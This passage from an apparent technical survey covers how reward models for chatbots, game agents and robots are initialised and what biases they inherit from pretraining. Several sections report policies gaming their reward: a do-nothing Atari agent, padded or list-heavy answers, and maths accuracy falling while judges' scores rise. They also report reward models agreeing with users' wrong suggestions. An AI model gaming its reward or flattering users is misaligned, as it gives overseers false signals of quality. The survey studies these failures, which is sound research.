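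This comparison uses the same reward model throughout, so differences in reward model size or data cannot hide a benefit from matching the reward model to the policy. But it does not control for how much each policy could improve, and all four policies had already been through post-training, unlike the Tulu SFT model. A reward model from another family can still clearly improve a policy, and the safest conclusion is that mismatched reward models sometimes train policies badly.

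### What developers use

According to Malik and colleagues, the first reward model usually starts from an SFT checkpoint. After a round of RLHF is complete, later reward models can start from the improved policy.

Some recent reward models start from SFT checkpoints and others from finished chat models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the policy and the reward models all start from the same SFT checkpoint of Gemma 9B. The paper's standard RLHF methods still use a linear head, and replacing it with a non-linear one did not improve them. Dou and colleagues report that the InternLM2 reward models also start from SFT checkpoints. The first Skywork reward models start from the finished chat versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

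Starting from the policy's own SFT checkpoint is a reasonable default, because it avoids the base model's weakness and any risk from a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. If the reward model will be used only for best-of-n sampling, there is less reason to match the policy, and the strongest available chat model may be better.

### An extra stage of pretraining on public preferences

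All of these starting models learned to write text rather than judge it. Some developers therefore add a stage after pretraining that trains the reward model to make comparisons before it sees the final preference data.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) first trained their models on millions of comparisons that people had already made for other reasons, such as votes on Stack Exchange answers and Reddit comments. They called this step preference model pretraining. They also used Wikipedia edits that removed vandalism, treating the repaired text as better than the vandalised version. They then fine-tuned the models on much smaller datasets about summaries, common sense and ethics.

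The extra stage helped most when there was little data for fine-tuning. With 500 comparisons, it significantly improved models with more than about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, large models still benefited, but less. The extra stage helped even when the public data had little in common with the final task.

One detail of the method made a surprising difference. Suppose people preferred answer A to answer B. Instead of training the model to score A above B, Askell and colleagues turned this into two comparisons by adding a label to the start of each text:

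- A with the label "good" should beat A with the label "bad".
- B with the label "bad" should beat B with the label "good".

The model therefore learned whether each answer was good or bad, rather than learning directly to rank one answer against another. After fine-tuning, this beat pretraining on the original comparisons by about 5 points with 500 fine-tuning comparisons and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers think this is because ordinary comparisons teach the model a fixed ranking, such as what is popular on Reddit, which it must later unlearn if the new task ranks things differently. An experiment with synthetic data supported this explanation.

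Anthropic's researchers kept the extra stage in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). All of their reward models went through language pretraining, then training on public comparisons, then training on human feedback. The learning rate was a tenth of its pretraining value in the second stage and a hundredth in the third.

*WorldPM* (2025) compared public forums as sources of training data. Reward models trained on Stack Exchange were more accurate on other datasets than those trained on Reddit or Quora. The Stack Exchange models performed almost as well as ArmoRM, and sometimes better.

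### Learning to recognise who wrote a response

Dou and colleagues developed POLAR, a reward pretraining method that needs no human judgements. It trains a reward model to tell whether two responses came from the same language model.

For each prompt x, one language model writes two responses, A₁ and A₂, and a different one writes B. The reward model reads the prompt and two responses at a time, and it should give a higher score to the pair with the same author:

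$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, A_1, A_2) - r(x, A_1, B)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, but the label depends on which model or checkpoint produced the text rather than on anyone's preference. The responses came from 184 language models and checkpoints, so the reward model had to detect many kinds of differences, including in ability.

A second stage teaches the reward model which differences people care about. People rank three responses to a prompt, and the best one becomes the reference. The model then learns to score the second-best response above the worst when comparing each with the reference. This stage used about 150,000 ranked examples.

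During policy training, POLAR scores each response against a reference answer to the same prompt. Dou and colleagues took these references from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary reward models don't need a reference, so the fairest way to test the pretraining is to remove one part of the method at a time. The table shows the InternLM3 8B policy's average score on 20 benchmarks after PPO with each version of POLAR.

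| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before PPO) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Ordinary reward model | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With reference answers and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

POLAR pretraining added 3.2 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger one. The reference answers added 1.9 and 1.0 points, respectively. Fine-tuning the policy directly on these answers left its score almost unchanged, at 56.4, so the gains did not come simply from showing the policy better answers.

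The reward models without POLAR pretraining predicted people's preferences nearly as well as those with it, and the difference became clear only when the models were used to train a policy.

For the larger reward model, the extra stage used 3.6 trillion tokens, almost as many as the 4 trillion in the original language model's pretraining. It took about 160,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 8 for fine-tuning on human rankings. The ablations do not include a model given the same amount of computation for further ordinary pretraining, so some of the gain may come simply from more training.

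POLAR's scores can also depend heavily on how closely a response resembles the reference. In one example, the task is to count how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a short statement that there are three. An exact copy of the reference scored 0.7, and a correct answer in slightly different words scored −1.3. A response that spelled out the word and correctly counted three r's scored −6.5, not far above the −9.5 for a short wrong answer. Training a policy with such a reference would strongly favour responses that leave out the working.

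## Does starting from a pretrained model also help reward models for agents?

Starting from a pretrained model probably helps if the model has learned from behaviour or video that resembles the task. In the published comparisons, agent reward models that start from a pretrained network usually need fewer labels or rank behaviour more accurately, but most of these comparisons also changed something besides the starting weights. For robots, a backbone pretrained on images and text also needed training on failed attempts.

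For years, reward models for agents had no obvious pretrained model to start from. A chatbot's policy is already a large pretrained network when reward modelling begins, but the Atari agents of Christiano and colleagues and their reward models both started with random weights. Researchers have since initialised agents' reward models with weights from policies trained to imitate people, reward models for earlier tasks, and models trained on images and text.

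### A reward model built on an imitation policy

Jelley and colleagues applied the language-model recipe to *Bleeding Edge*, an online console game for two teams of four. They used a small part of a match, in which a player starts at one of four points on an island and has to reach one of three jumppads. This takes a good player about ten seconds. Human players use all three, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used the same one.

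A transformer policy with 103 million parameters, built like GPT-2, first learned to imitate people from 9,875 hours of recorded play. It receives the screen image ten times a second and predicts the player's next button presses and joystick movements from the last 32 images, or about three seconds of play. This policy reached a jumppad in 56% of episodes, and fine-tuning it on 300 successful runs raised that to 89%.

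The reward model scores a run in three steps:

1. The fine-tuned policy, with its weights frozen, reads up to 100 pictures and produces 1,024 numbers for each.
2. A small network turns each set of 1,024 numbers into three.
3. Another small network reads all 300 of these numbers and produces one reward for the whole run.

Only the two small networks train on comparisons. Together they have about 340,000 weights, or 0.3% of the policy's size. The backbone is frozen and the head is non-linear, whereas the usual approach for language models trains the backbone too.

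The fine-tuned agent played 2,400 runs, 1,000 for training the reward model and 1,400 for testing it. A program supplied the preferences by ranking runs that reached the chosen jumppad above runs that reached another one, and those above runs that reached none. Within each group it preferred shorter runs. Comparing every pair of training runs gives about 500,000 comparisons.

As a baseline, the researchers replaced the policy's representation with a random projection, which uses fixed random weights to combine the 49,152 pixel values of each picture into 512 numbers. The reward model built on the policy was more accurate than this baseline at every amount of data. It passed 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons, which can be made from only 15 runs, and came close to 100% with 500,000.

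### A weak baseline and an easy task

The experiment shows that a policy trained to imitate people contains information useful for judging play. It is weaker evidence that pretraining beats training from scratch, because a random projection is a weak baseline. The projection learns nothing about images, covers one picture at a time instead of 32, and gives the small networks half as many numbers as input. A fairer baseline would be a convolutional network trained from random weights on the same comparisons, like the one Christiano and colleagues used for Atari. Jelley and colleagues did not test such a network, which might well need more than 100 comparisons.

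The comparisons were also easier than they look. The researchers padded short runs to 100 steps with black pictures, so the number of black pictures shows how long a run took. Runs that fail to reach a jumppad continue until time is up, and within each group the shorter run is preferred. Length is therefore enough to decide every comparison except those between a run that reaches the chosen jumppad and one that reaches another. If about 30% of runs reach the chosen jumppad, 60% another and 10% none, a rule that always prefers the shorter run would be right about 80% of the time, assuming the routes take equally long. An accuracy of 90% is better than that, but the improvement is smaller than the usual comparison with 50% suggests.

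When the right-hand jumppad was the goal, the baseline's accuracy strangely fell to about 20% as the number of comparisons grew. Jelley and colleagues suggest that it learned to prefer short runs from one particular starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to that jumppad began. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the test runs came from the same agent and the labels themselves favour short runs, so such a rule should score above 50%. Something may have gone wrong in training, which is another reason not to give much weight to the size of the gap.

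### Did the reward models train good policies?

The reward models built on the policy were good enough to train it. Jelley and colleagues ran 9,600 episodes of reinforcement learning, about a day of play, and updated only the policy's last layers. The agent learned to go to the left-hand jumppad consistently with every reward model, including the one trained on 100 comparisons, and generally learned faster with the more accurate ones. They did not need a KL penalty, probably because most of the policy was fixed.

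Teaching the agent to go right was harder, and after a day it succeeded only about 40% of the time. The reward model was probably not at fault, because in half of the episodes the agent almost never reached the right-hand jumppad to earn a reward. Only 1% of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to that jumppad began at the two starting points on the right. The researchers solved this problem by first training the agent to imitate the 20% of recorded runs that the reward model scored highest.

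The same reward models could also train the original imitation policy, before it was fine-tuned on 300 runs. Its behaviour is more varied than the runs the reward models were trained on, so this result is mild evidence that they generalise. Training was slower, though, and ended at a lower success rate.

None of these experiments trained a policy on the random-projection reward models, so they do not show how much the pretrained representation helped at this stage. The closest comparison was with policies trained only on the 300 successful runs, each with a reward model built on that policy and trained on 500,000 comparisons. The agent pretrained on 9,875 hours of play learned to go left better than one of these policies of the same size, but learned to go right worse. Results varied a lot between runs, and the comparison changed the policy as well as the reward model.

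### An agent that follows spoken-style instructions

Two years earlier, DeepMind had already started a reward model from an imitation policy and trained the whole network. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) used a simulated house where an agent carries out a player's typed requests, such as putting a tissue roll on the bathtub, or answers questions.

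The researchers asked people to watch one episode at a time and mark the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake, rather than compare two episodes. Two five-minute episodes may differ in their rooms, requests and conversations, which makes them harder to compare than two answers to the same prompt. The researchers collected about 5.1 million marks on 365,000 episodes.

Each mark becomes a comparison between two moments in the same episode. The reward model computes a number U from everything that has happened so far. If a person marked progress between an earlier moment s and a later moment t, the loss is

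$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(U(t) - U(s)\big)$$

This is again the Bradley–Terry loss, with U(s) and U(t) swapped for a mistake. The reward at each step is the change in U, so if picking up the right object raises U from 0.2 to 0.9, the agent earns 0.7. If it drops the object and U falls back to 0.2, it loses that 0.7, so repeatedly picking up and dropping the object earns nothing overall.

The reward model has the same architecture as the agent, including a memory that carries information from earlier in the episode, plus a small head that outputs U. Its weights start as a copy of the imitation agent's. It is then trained on the marks, on imitation and on matching pictures to words, with equal weight on all three losses. Abramson and colleagues report that the two extra losses helped. These losses resemble the text loss that Yang and colleagues later added to reward models for language.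 In a third of the training episodes, the researchers swapped in the wrong instruction or the wrong answer so that the reward model had to use the words.

In live tests, people judged 89% of the trained agent's interactions successful, 93% of the rate for human players. On a scripted task of putting one object next to another, the agent succeeded about twice as often as the one trained only by imitation. These results show that the approach can work for long, open-ended episodes, but the paper describes no reward model that started from random weights, so we can't tell how much the starting weights contributed.

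### Linear rewards on learned features

A smaller design keeps the advantages of a linear reward but uses a network to learn the features. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, applied it to five Atari games, using 12 ranked recordings of mediocre play for each. Each game's recordings give 66 pairwise comparisons.

Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to summarise the state of the game in 64 numbers. The network learns to rank the recordings, and it also learns from four tasks that need no labels: working out which action led from one state to the next, predicting the next state, estimating how far apart in time two states are, and reconstructing the picture. The researchers then freeze the network and make the reward a weighted sum of the 64 numbers. For a whole trajectory τ, this gives

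$$r(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} w \cdot \phi(s) = w \cdot \Phi_\tau$$

where φ(s) is the summary of state s and Φ_τ is the sum of these summaries over the trajectory. The sums need computing only once. After that, testing a new set of weights takes fewer than 800 multiplications (64 for each of the 12 recordings), and a laptop can draw 100,000 plausible sets of weights in five minutes. The result is a range of rewards that fit the comparisons, as in the driving study of Sadigh and colleagues, but without features written by hand.

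Policies trained on the average of these rewards beat the best recording in all five games. In three of the five, they also beat T-REX, an earlier method that trains a single reward network on the rankings alone. In Breakout, for example, they scored 391 on average, compared with 221 for T-REX. Training the features on rankings and the other tasks together worked better than using either alone. The network learned everything from the same 12 recordings, so the benefit did not require any outside data.

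The spread of predicted rewards can also expose an exploit. In Beam Rider, an agent that did nothing survived for almost 100,000 steps and scored zero. Its average predicted reward was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best real policy, because the learned reward functions tended to give a small reward for every step survived. But its predicted reward varied widely between those functions, and at the 5th percentile it was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best real policy.

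This warning was less reliable in Breakout. The 5th percentile was 1.0 for the do-nothing agent but −370 for an excellent policy, because the policy played far better than anything in the recordings. Adding one ranked recording of each agent corrected both estimates. Even with a pretrained representation, the reward model still needed labels on new behaviour, but two labelled runs were enough here.

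### Learning a starting point from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrained the reward model itself on comparisons from ten earlier tasks, which gave it a starting point for learning new ones. The tasks came from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as opening doors and closing windows.

Ordinary pretraining would look for weights that fit all ten tasks at once, which is impossible when they reward different things. Hejna and Sadigh instead used MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which looks for weights that will fit any of the tasks after a little more training:

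$$\min_{\psi} \sum_{i} L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big)$$

Here ψ is the starting weights, L_i is the preference loss on task i, and α is the learning rate. The expression in brackets gives the weights after one gradient step on that task, so the method evaluates starting weights by how well the reward model does after that step. On a new task, the reward model is reset to the starting weights each time new labels arrive and retrained on all the labels so far, much as Ziegler and colleagues restarted theirs from the language model.

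On six new tasks, the method used one twentieth as many synthetic labels as the original PEBBLE experiments used at most. With so few labels, PEBBLE could not learn a useful policy, while training with the pretrained reward model worked as well as training with the true reward on every task except pressing a button.

This study also has the fairest test of starting weights among the early work on agents. One version started from the pretrained weights but trained the same way as PEBBLE, without returning to them later. It generally did better than PEBBLE, which suggests that the pretrained weights helped. It did worse than the full method, so how the reward model used the weights also mattered.

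The benefit carried over to a physical robot arm, though the researchers trained the policies in simulation with synthetic labels. When moving to an unmarked position, the arm stopped about 6 cm away on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE.

With human labels, pretraining helped on closing a window but not on closing a door. With PEBBLE, the arm made progress by slamming into the door, while the pretrained reward model gave more reward for grasping the handle first, as earlier tasks had required. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better on a task very unlike the earlier ones.

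### Robot reward models built on vision-language models

Since 2025, many reward models for robots have started from a vision-language model, a language model that can also process images or video. Researchers hope that such a model can already recognise a drawer and interpret the word "open", so that it can judge tasks and robots absent from its training data. The reward models in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) both start from the Qwen3-VL family.

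| | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 4 or 8 billion parameters, image encoder frozen | 4 billion parameters |
| Input | Instruction and video | Instruction and one or two videos, 8 frames each |
| Output | A score from 1 to 5 for the whole episode | Progress and success at each frame, and a choice between two videos |
| Training data | 45,072 scored episodes | Over 1 million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including some videos of people |

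Both differ from the reward models described so far because most of their labels come from the data rather than from people's stated preferences. They learn whether a robot is following its instructions, which is narrower than learning what a person might like about how the robot follows them.

Public robot data consists mostly of successful demonstrations, so both teams had to produce examples of failure. Lee and colleagues kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and no success if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Liang and colleagues collected real and simulated failures, paired videos with the wrong instruction, and played parts of successful videos backwards.

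Robometer adds three small heads to the backbone. A special token follows each frame of the first video, and two heads use its representation to predict how far the task has progressed and whether it is finished. Another token comes at the end, and a third head uses its representation, which depends on both videos, to predict which video is better. When Robometer is used to train a policy, the reward is the predicted progress. The comparisons let the backbone learn from failed attempts, for which nobody knows the right progress score at each frame.

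### Results on new tasks and robots

Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward on 2,831 episodes whose scores people had checked and whose instructions did not appear in training. The 8-billion-parameter version was wrong by 0.67 points on average on the five-point scale. The same Qwen model without RoboReward's training was wrong by 0.89, and GPT-5 mini, the best of the general-purpose models from 2025 in the test, was wrong by 0.69. RoboReward's accuracy varied, and its average error was 1.39 on videos from one two-armed robot.

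They also used RoboReward to train a real robot arm on two tasks it had not seen. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model trained for reasoning about robots.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
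| A person | 75% | 90% |

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer in new scenes at three institutions, with some robots that were not in its training data. They measured how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. Robometer scored 0.64, which means it ordered about 82% of pairs correctly if there are no ties. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data instead of its own larger dataset, so the larger dataset explains much of its lead.

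On a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised a pretrained policy's success on one task from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward sometimes gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged RoboReward, because Liang and colleagues used its smaller version and relied on its scores both to reward the policy and to decide when to end an episode. Robometer also helped on SO-101, a robot absent from its training data. Policies trained there on a fixed set of good and bad recordings succeeded 2.4 times as often with Robometer as with the best alternative reward.

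### How much of this comes from the pretrained backbone?

Liang and colleagues tried to answer this by replacing the vision-language model with a 500-million-parameter transformer based on an earlier system, ReWiND. The table shows the rank correlation for each version.

| Version | Unseen tasks in simulation | New real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, trained on progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL, with comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 |
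| Qwen3-VL, with comparisons and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| ReWiND-style network | −0.14 | 0.01 |

The ReWiND-style network could not rank attempts at all, even after training on the full million trajectories. Liang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained backbone is essential. Pretraining very likely helps, but the network that replaced the backbone also had a different design and an eighth as many parameters. Training the Qwen architecture from random weights would isolate the effect of pretraining.

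The table also shows that training after pretraining matters a lot. With the same backbone, training on comparisons and failed attempts doubled the score in real scenes. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues started from a Qwen model that was already a passable judge, with an average error of 1.03. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter version without the artificial failures, on data that was largely successes, raised the error to 1.45. With the failures included, the error was 0.85.

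Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the starting weights. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two models in the same way on RoboFAC, a separate set of 11,000 robot successes and failures. Starting from plain Qwen3-VL gave a rank correlation of 0.10, while starting from Robometer gave 0.80. Robometer without this fine-tuning scored 0.44. The architecture and the new data were the same, so nearly all the difference must come from Robometer's earlier training on robot videos. Askell and colleagues found something similar for language, where an extra training stage on public preferences helped most when the final dataset was small. The gap is much larger for robots, perhaps because a vision-language model has seen few videos of a gripper almost succeeding.

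### What makes agents harder than text

A reward model's backbone can usually read a language model's whole response, but it often has to score an agent's behaviour from a small part of what happened. Five minutes of play at ten frames a second is 3,000 frames, and Robometer reads eight at a time. Those eight always include the first and current frames, but they may miss an important event in between. Liang and colleagues name long tasks as a weakness for this reason.

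Camera images also don't show the forces that determine whether a cup is safely in the robot's grip. Robometer may therefore reward a bad grasp until the cup visibly slips, and its backbone cannot make up for the missing information.

A vision-language model also hasn't learned from the signals that move a particular robot. RoboReward and Robometer avoid this problem by judging only the video. One reward model can then serve many robots, but two movements that look alike get the same reward, even if one strains the motors. Jelley and colleagues' policy had learned to predict joystick movements, so its representation was tied to the controls of its own game and would be of little use in another.

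An agent's policy has often learned too little to be a good starting point for its reward model. A simulated robot's policy that starts from random weights has learned nothing when the reward model needs its first labels, and even after full training it may have learned only how to walk. This may be part of why Ibarz and colleagues had no success copying their Atari policy's weights into the reward model. The imitation policies of DeepMind and of Jelley and colleagues had first learned from large amounts of human play, but few robots have such data. For most robots, a separate vision-language model is a more practical starting point.

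## What does a reward model inherit from the weights it starts from?

A reward model inherits preferences as well as knowledge from the language model it starts from. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can rank answers differently because they started from different language models. Reward models that start from the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. Training on comparisons weakens the inherited preferences but does not always remove them.

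### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A language model's vocabulary is finite, so one can find the highest- and lowest-reward one-token answers with certainty by scoring every token.

In an earlier study, the group had noticed a difference between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". To see whether this pattern was general, the group tested ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 models. They used 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half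 for the worst.

They sorted the answers with a dictionary that psychologists developed to measure two kinds of concern. Agency words are about individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words are about relationships ("love", "friends").

When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were prompted for the worst thing, as expected if the ranks reflect values. The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a random rank from the group that favours a category would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time.

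Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten top-scoring tokens of both Gemma-based and Llama-based models, but by a smaller margin for Llama. On average, a Gemma-based model's top ten included 5 communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less clear results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher under both prompts, so these differences may have more to do with the words than with values.

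### Tracing the difference to pretraining

The ten reward models also differed in size and training data. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the underlying language models. They computed how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each of 82 agency and communion nouns as an answer.

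The chat versions of the two models differed in the same way as the reward models, and so did the pretrained versions, before any instruction tuning. At least part of the difference therefore existed before reward-model training.

The difference extends beyond two small models. The researchers compared each Gemma 2 chat model with each Llama 3 chat model up to 70 billion parameters, using a score based on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" was more typical of Llama and "Love" of Gemma, and the gap generally grew with model size.

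### How much of the difference does training remove?

To isolate the effect of the starting weights, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same comparisons and training settings for both. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and used each saved version to score the whole vocabulary again.

With 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps. At 16 comparisons per step, those steps covered about 64,000 comparisons, which is most of the first pass over the data. The gap then stayed roughly constant for the rest of the two passes. Both models had moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for words like "neighbors", while the Llama-based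 model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "decision".

They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different collection. The source of the data mattered little, but more data narrowed the gap between these two families, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. The Skywork collection has fewer than that, while Meta had more than ten times as many for *Llama 2*.

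The figure of 100,000 does not carry over to other models. The researchers' reward model built from Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap to the other two remained after 106,000 comparisons, and on the Skywork data the gap seemed to widen during training. The reward models that Yang and colleagues trained with their text loss also kept a large gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that loss preserves more of the original model.

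All of these new runs used LoRA. Training every weight instead might remove more of the inherited preference, or remove it with less data.

### What can one-word answers show?

The main limitation is the reliance on one-word answers, which people rarely ask a chatbot for. Short answers restrict which prompts researchers can study, and single tokens are hard to compare when models divide text differently. Christian and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens showed the same patterns as single tokens, but they call this evidence preliminary. They also examined only a few dimensions of value, trained reward models only at the small end of the size range, and did not identify how the preference passes from one model to the other.

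Preferences about single tokens can differ from preferences about full responses. Elle, a co-author of the 2026 study, and others found that reward models scored isolated tokens exclusive to African American Vernacular English above tokens exclusive to Standard American English. In full passages of reasoning, the models penalised the same dialect, by an amount that depended on the task and the model. A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is therefore good evidence that starting weights affect rewards, but weak evidence about how a reward model will judge a full response.

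Christian and colleagues cite one independent result that agrees with theirs. Murthy and colleagues (2026) tracked how language models trade off values during RLHF and found that the choice of starting model had a lasting effect. There too, the gaps were largest at the start of training and narrowed but did not close.

### Starting weights or preference data?

Reward models also acquire biases from preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines biases towards features such as length, vagueness and list formatting, and traces them to differences between preferred and rejected responses in widely used training data.

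*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including some that share a training recipe but not a starting model, so the two influences can be compared. The table shows how often three of the models favoured a wrong answer because the user had suggested it, on questions they otherwise got right. It also shows the correlation between their preference for confident wording and whether they could identify the correct answer, where higher is better.

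| Training recipe | Starting model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Confidence matched correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 0.35 |
| Skywork V2 | Qwen3 8B | 24% | 0.18 |
| Malik and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.27 |

Changing the recipe shifted agreement with the user by 27 points, compared with 7 points for changing the starting model. For confidence, the starting model mattered more. Three reward models are too few to establish a rule, and the questions in the agreement test differed between them, but the results suggest that some biases come mainly from the recipe and others mainly from the starting model.

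Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower rewards to text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. This pattern could help explain why Malik and colleagues got better policies when the reward model and the policy shared a starting model. But public preference datasets contain many responses from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, so a reward model could also learn these styles from its training data.

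### Why reward models with a common start fail together

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models' mistakes depend on pretraining. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

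On familiar data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one reward model picked the best of many responses and the others scored its choice, those from the same pretraining run scored it higher than those from other runs did. This gap remained in larger models.

This is probably because the comparisons constrain the reward only on responses similar to those in the data. For unusual responses, the reward depends on how the backbone represents them, and fine-tuning changes the backbone only slightly. If the pretrained backbone represents an evasive answer much as it represents a helpful one, every reward model built on it may overrate the evasive answer.

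This limits what an ensemble can do. If each of M reward models has a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two models' errors is c, the typical error of their average is

$$s\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{M}}$$

Averaging five models cuts the error by 55% if their errors are uncorrelated (c = 0), but by only 23% if c = 0.5. At c = 0.5, even an unlimited number of models would cut it by only 29%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for policies: as an ensemble grows, its ideal policy converges to the ideal policy for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

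Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that shared a pretraining run with ensembles of five that each came from a different run. For the largest reward models, the table shows how often the summary each type of ensemble picked by best-of-n beat an ordinary summary from the same SFT policy.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
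| Five models, different pretrainings | 90% |

The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, PaLM 2, was not trained on those comparisons. It also rated the ensemble with different pretrainings best for summaries, but its ratings for chatbot answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of ensemble.

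Overoptimisation was most common in policies trained with single reward models and rarest in those trained with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, but even these ensembles did not prevent it. Policies trained to be helpful began to use lists in about half of their answers, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. The members had different pretraining seeds but the same architecture, kind of pretraining text and fine-tuning data, any of which could lead to shared errors.

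Even using different model families may not stop a policy from exploiting its reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to solve maths problems from the average judgement of four language models (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). Its accuracy rose at first, then fell with further training while the average judgement kept improving. The judges answered "Yes" or "No" rather than being reward models trained on comparisons, and one was the policy itself, so they were a weaker defence than four separate reward models would be.

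### Averaging the weights themselves

A common start can also be useful. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model and average their weights instead of their scores:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Here φᵢ is the full set of weights of reward model i. The result is a single network, so scoring a response takes no more compute than it would with one ordinary reward model, whereas an ensemble of six takes six times as much.

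Averaging the weights of networks trained separately from scratch usually fails, because the networks can compute the same feature in different units. Suppose network A computes accuracy in its first unit and clarity in its second, then adds them with weights 2 and 1. Network B computes clarity first and accuracy second, with weights 1 and 2. Both give a reward of 2 × accuracy + clarity. In the averaged network, each unit computes half of accuracy plus half of clarity, and each has a weight of 1.5. Its reward is 1.5 × accuracy + 1.5 × clarity, so it counts the two equally, although both original networks counted accuracy double.

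Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model keep their features in matching places. Ramé and colleagues also trained the scalar head first to limit feature distortion. They varied the models by changing the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, or by starting from different checkpoints of one SFT run.

Networks may not always need a common pretrained start to be averaged. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) shows that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged after independent training if their output probabilities are adjusted, but this result does not concern reward models.

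In tests of WARM on Reddit summaries, a large language model supplied the preferences. A policy trained with the averaged weights of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. The same language model judged the results, so this figure measures agreement with that model rather than with people. Averaging the weights of two reward models also led to better policies than averaging their scores.

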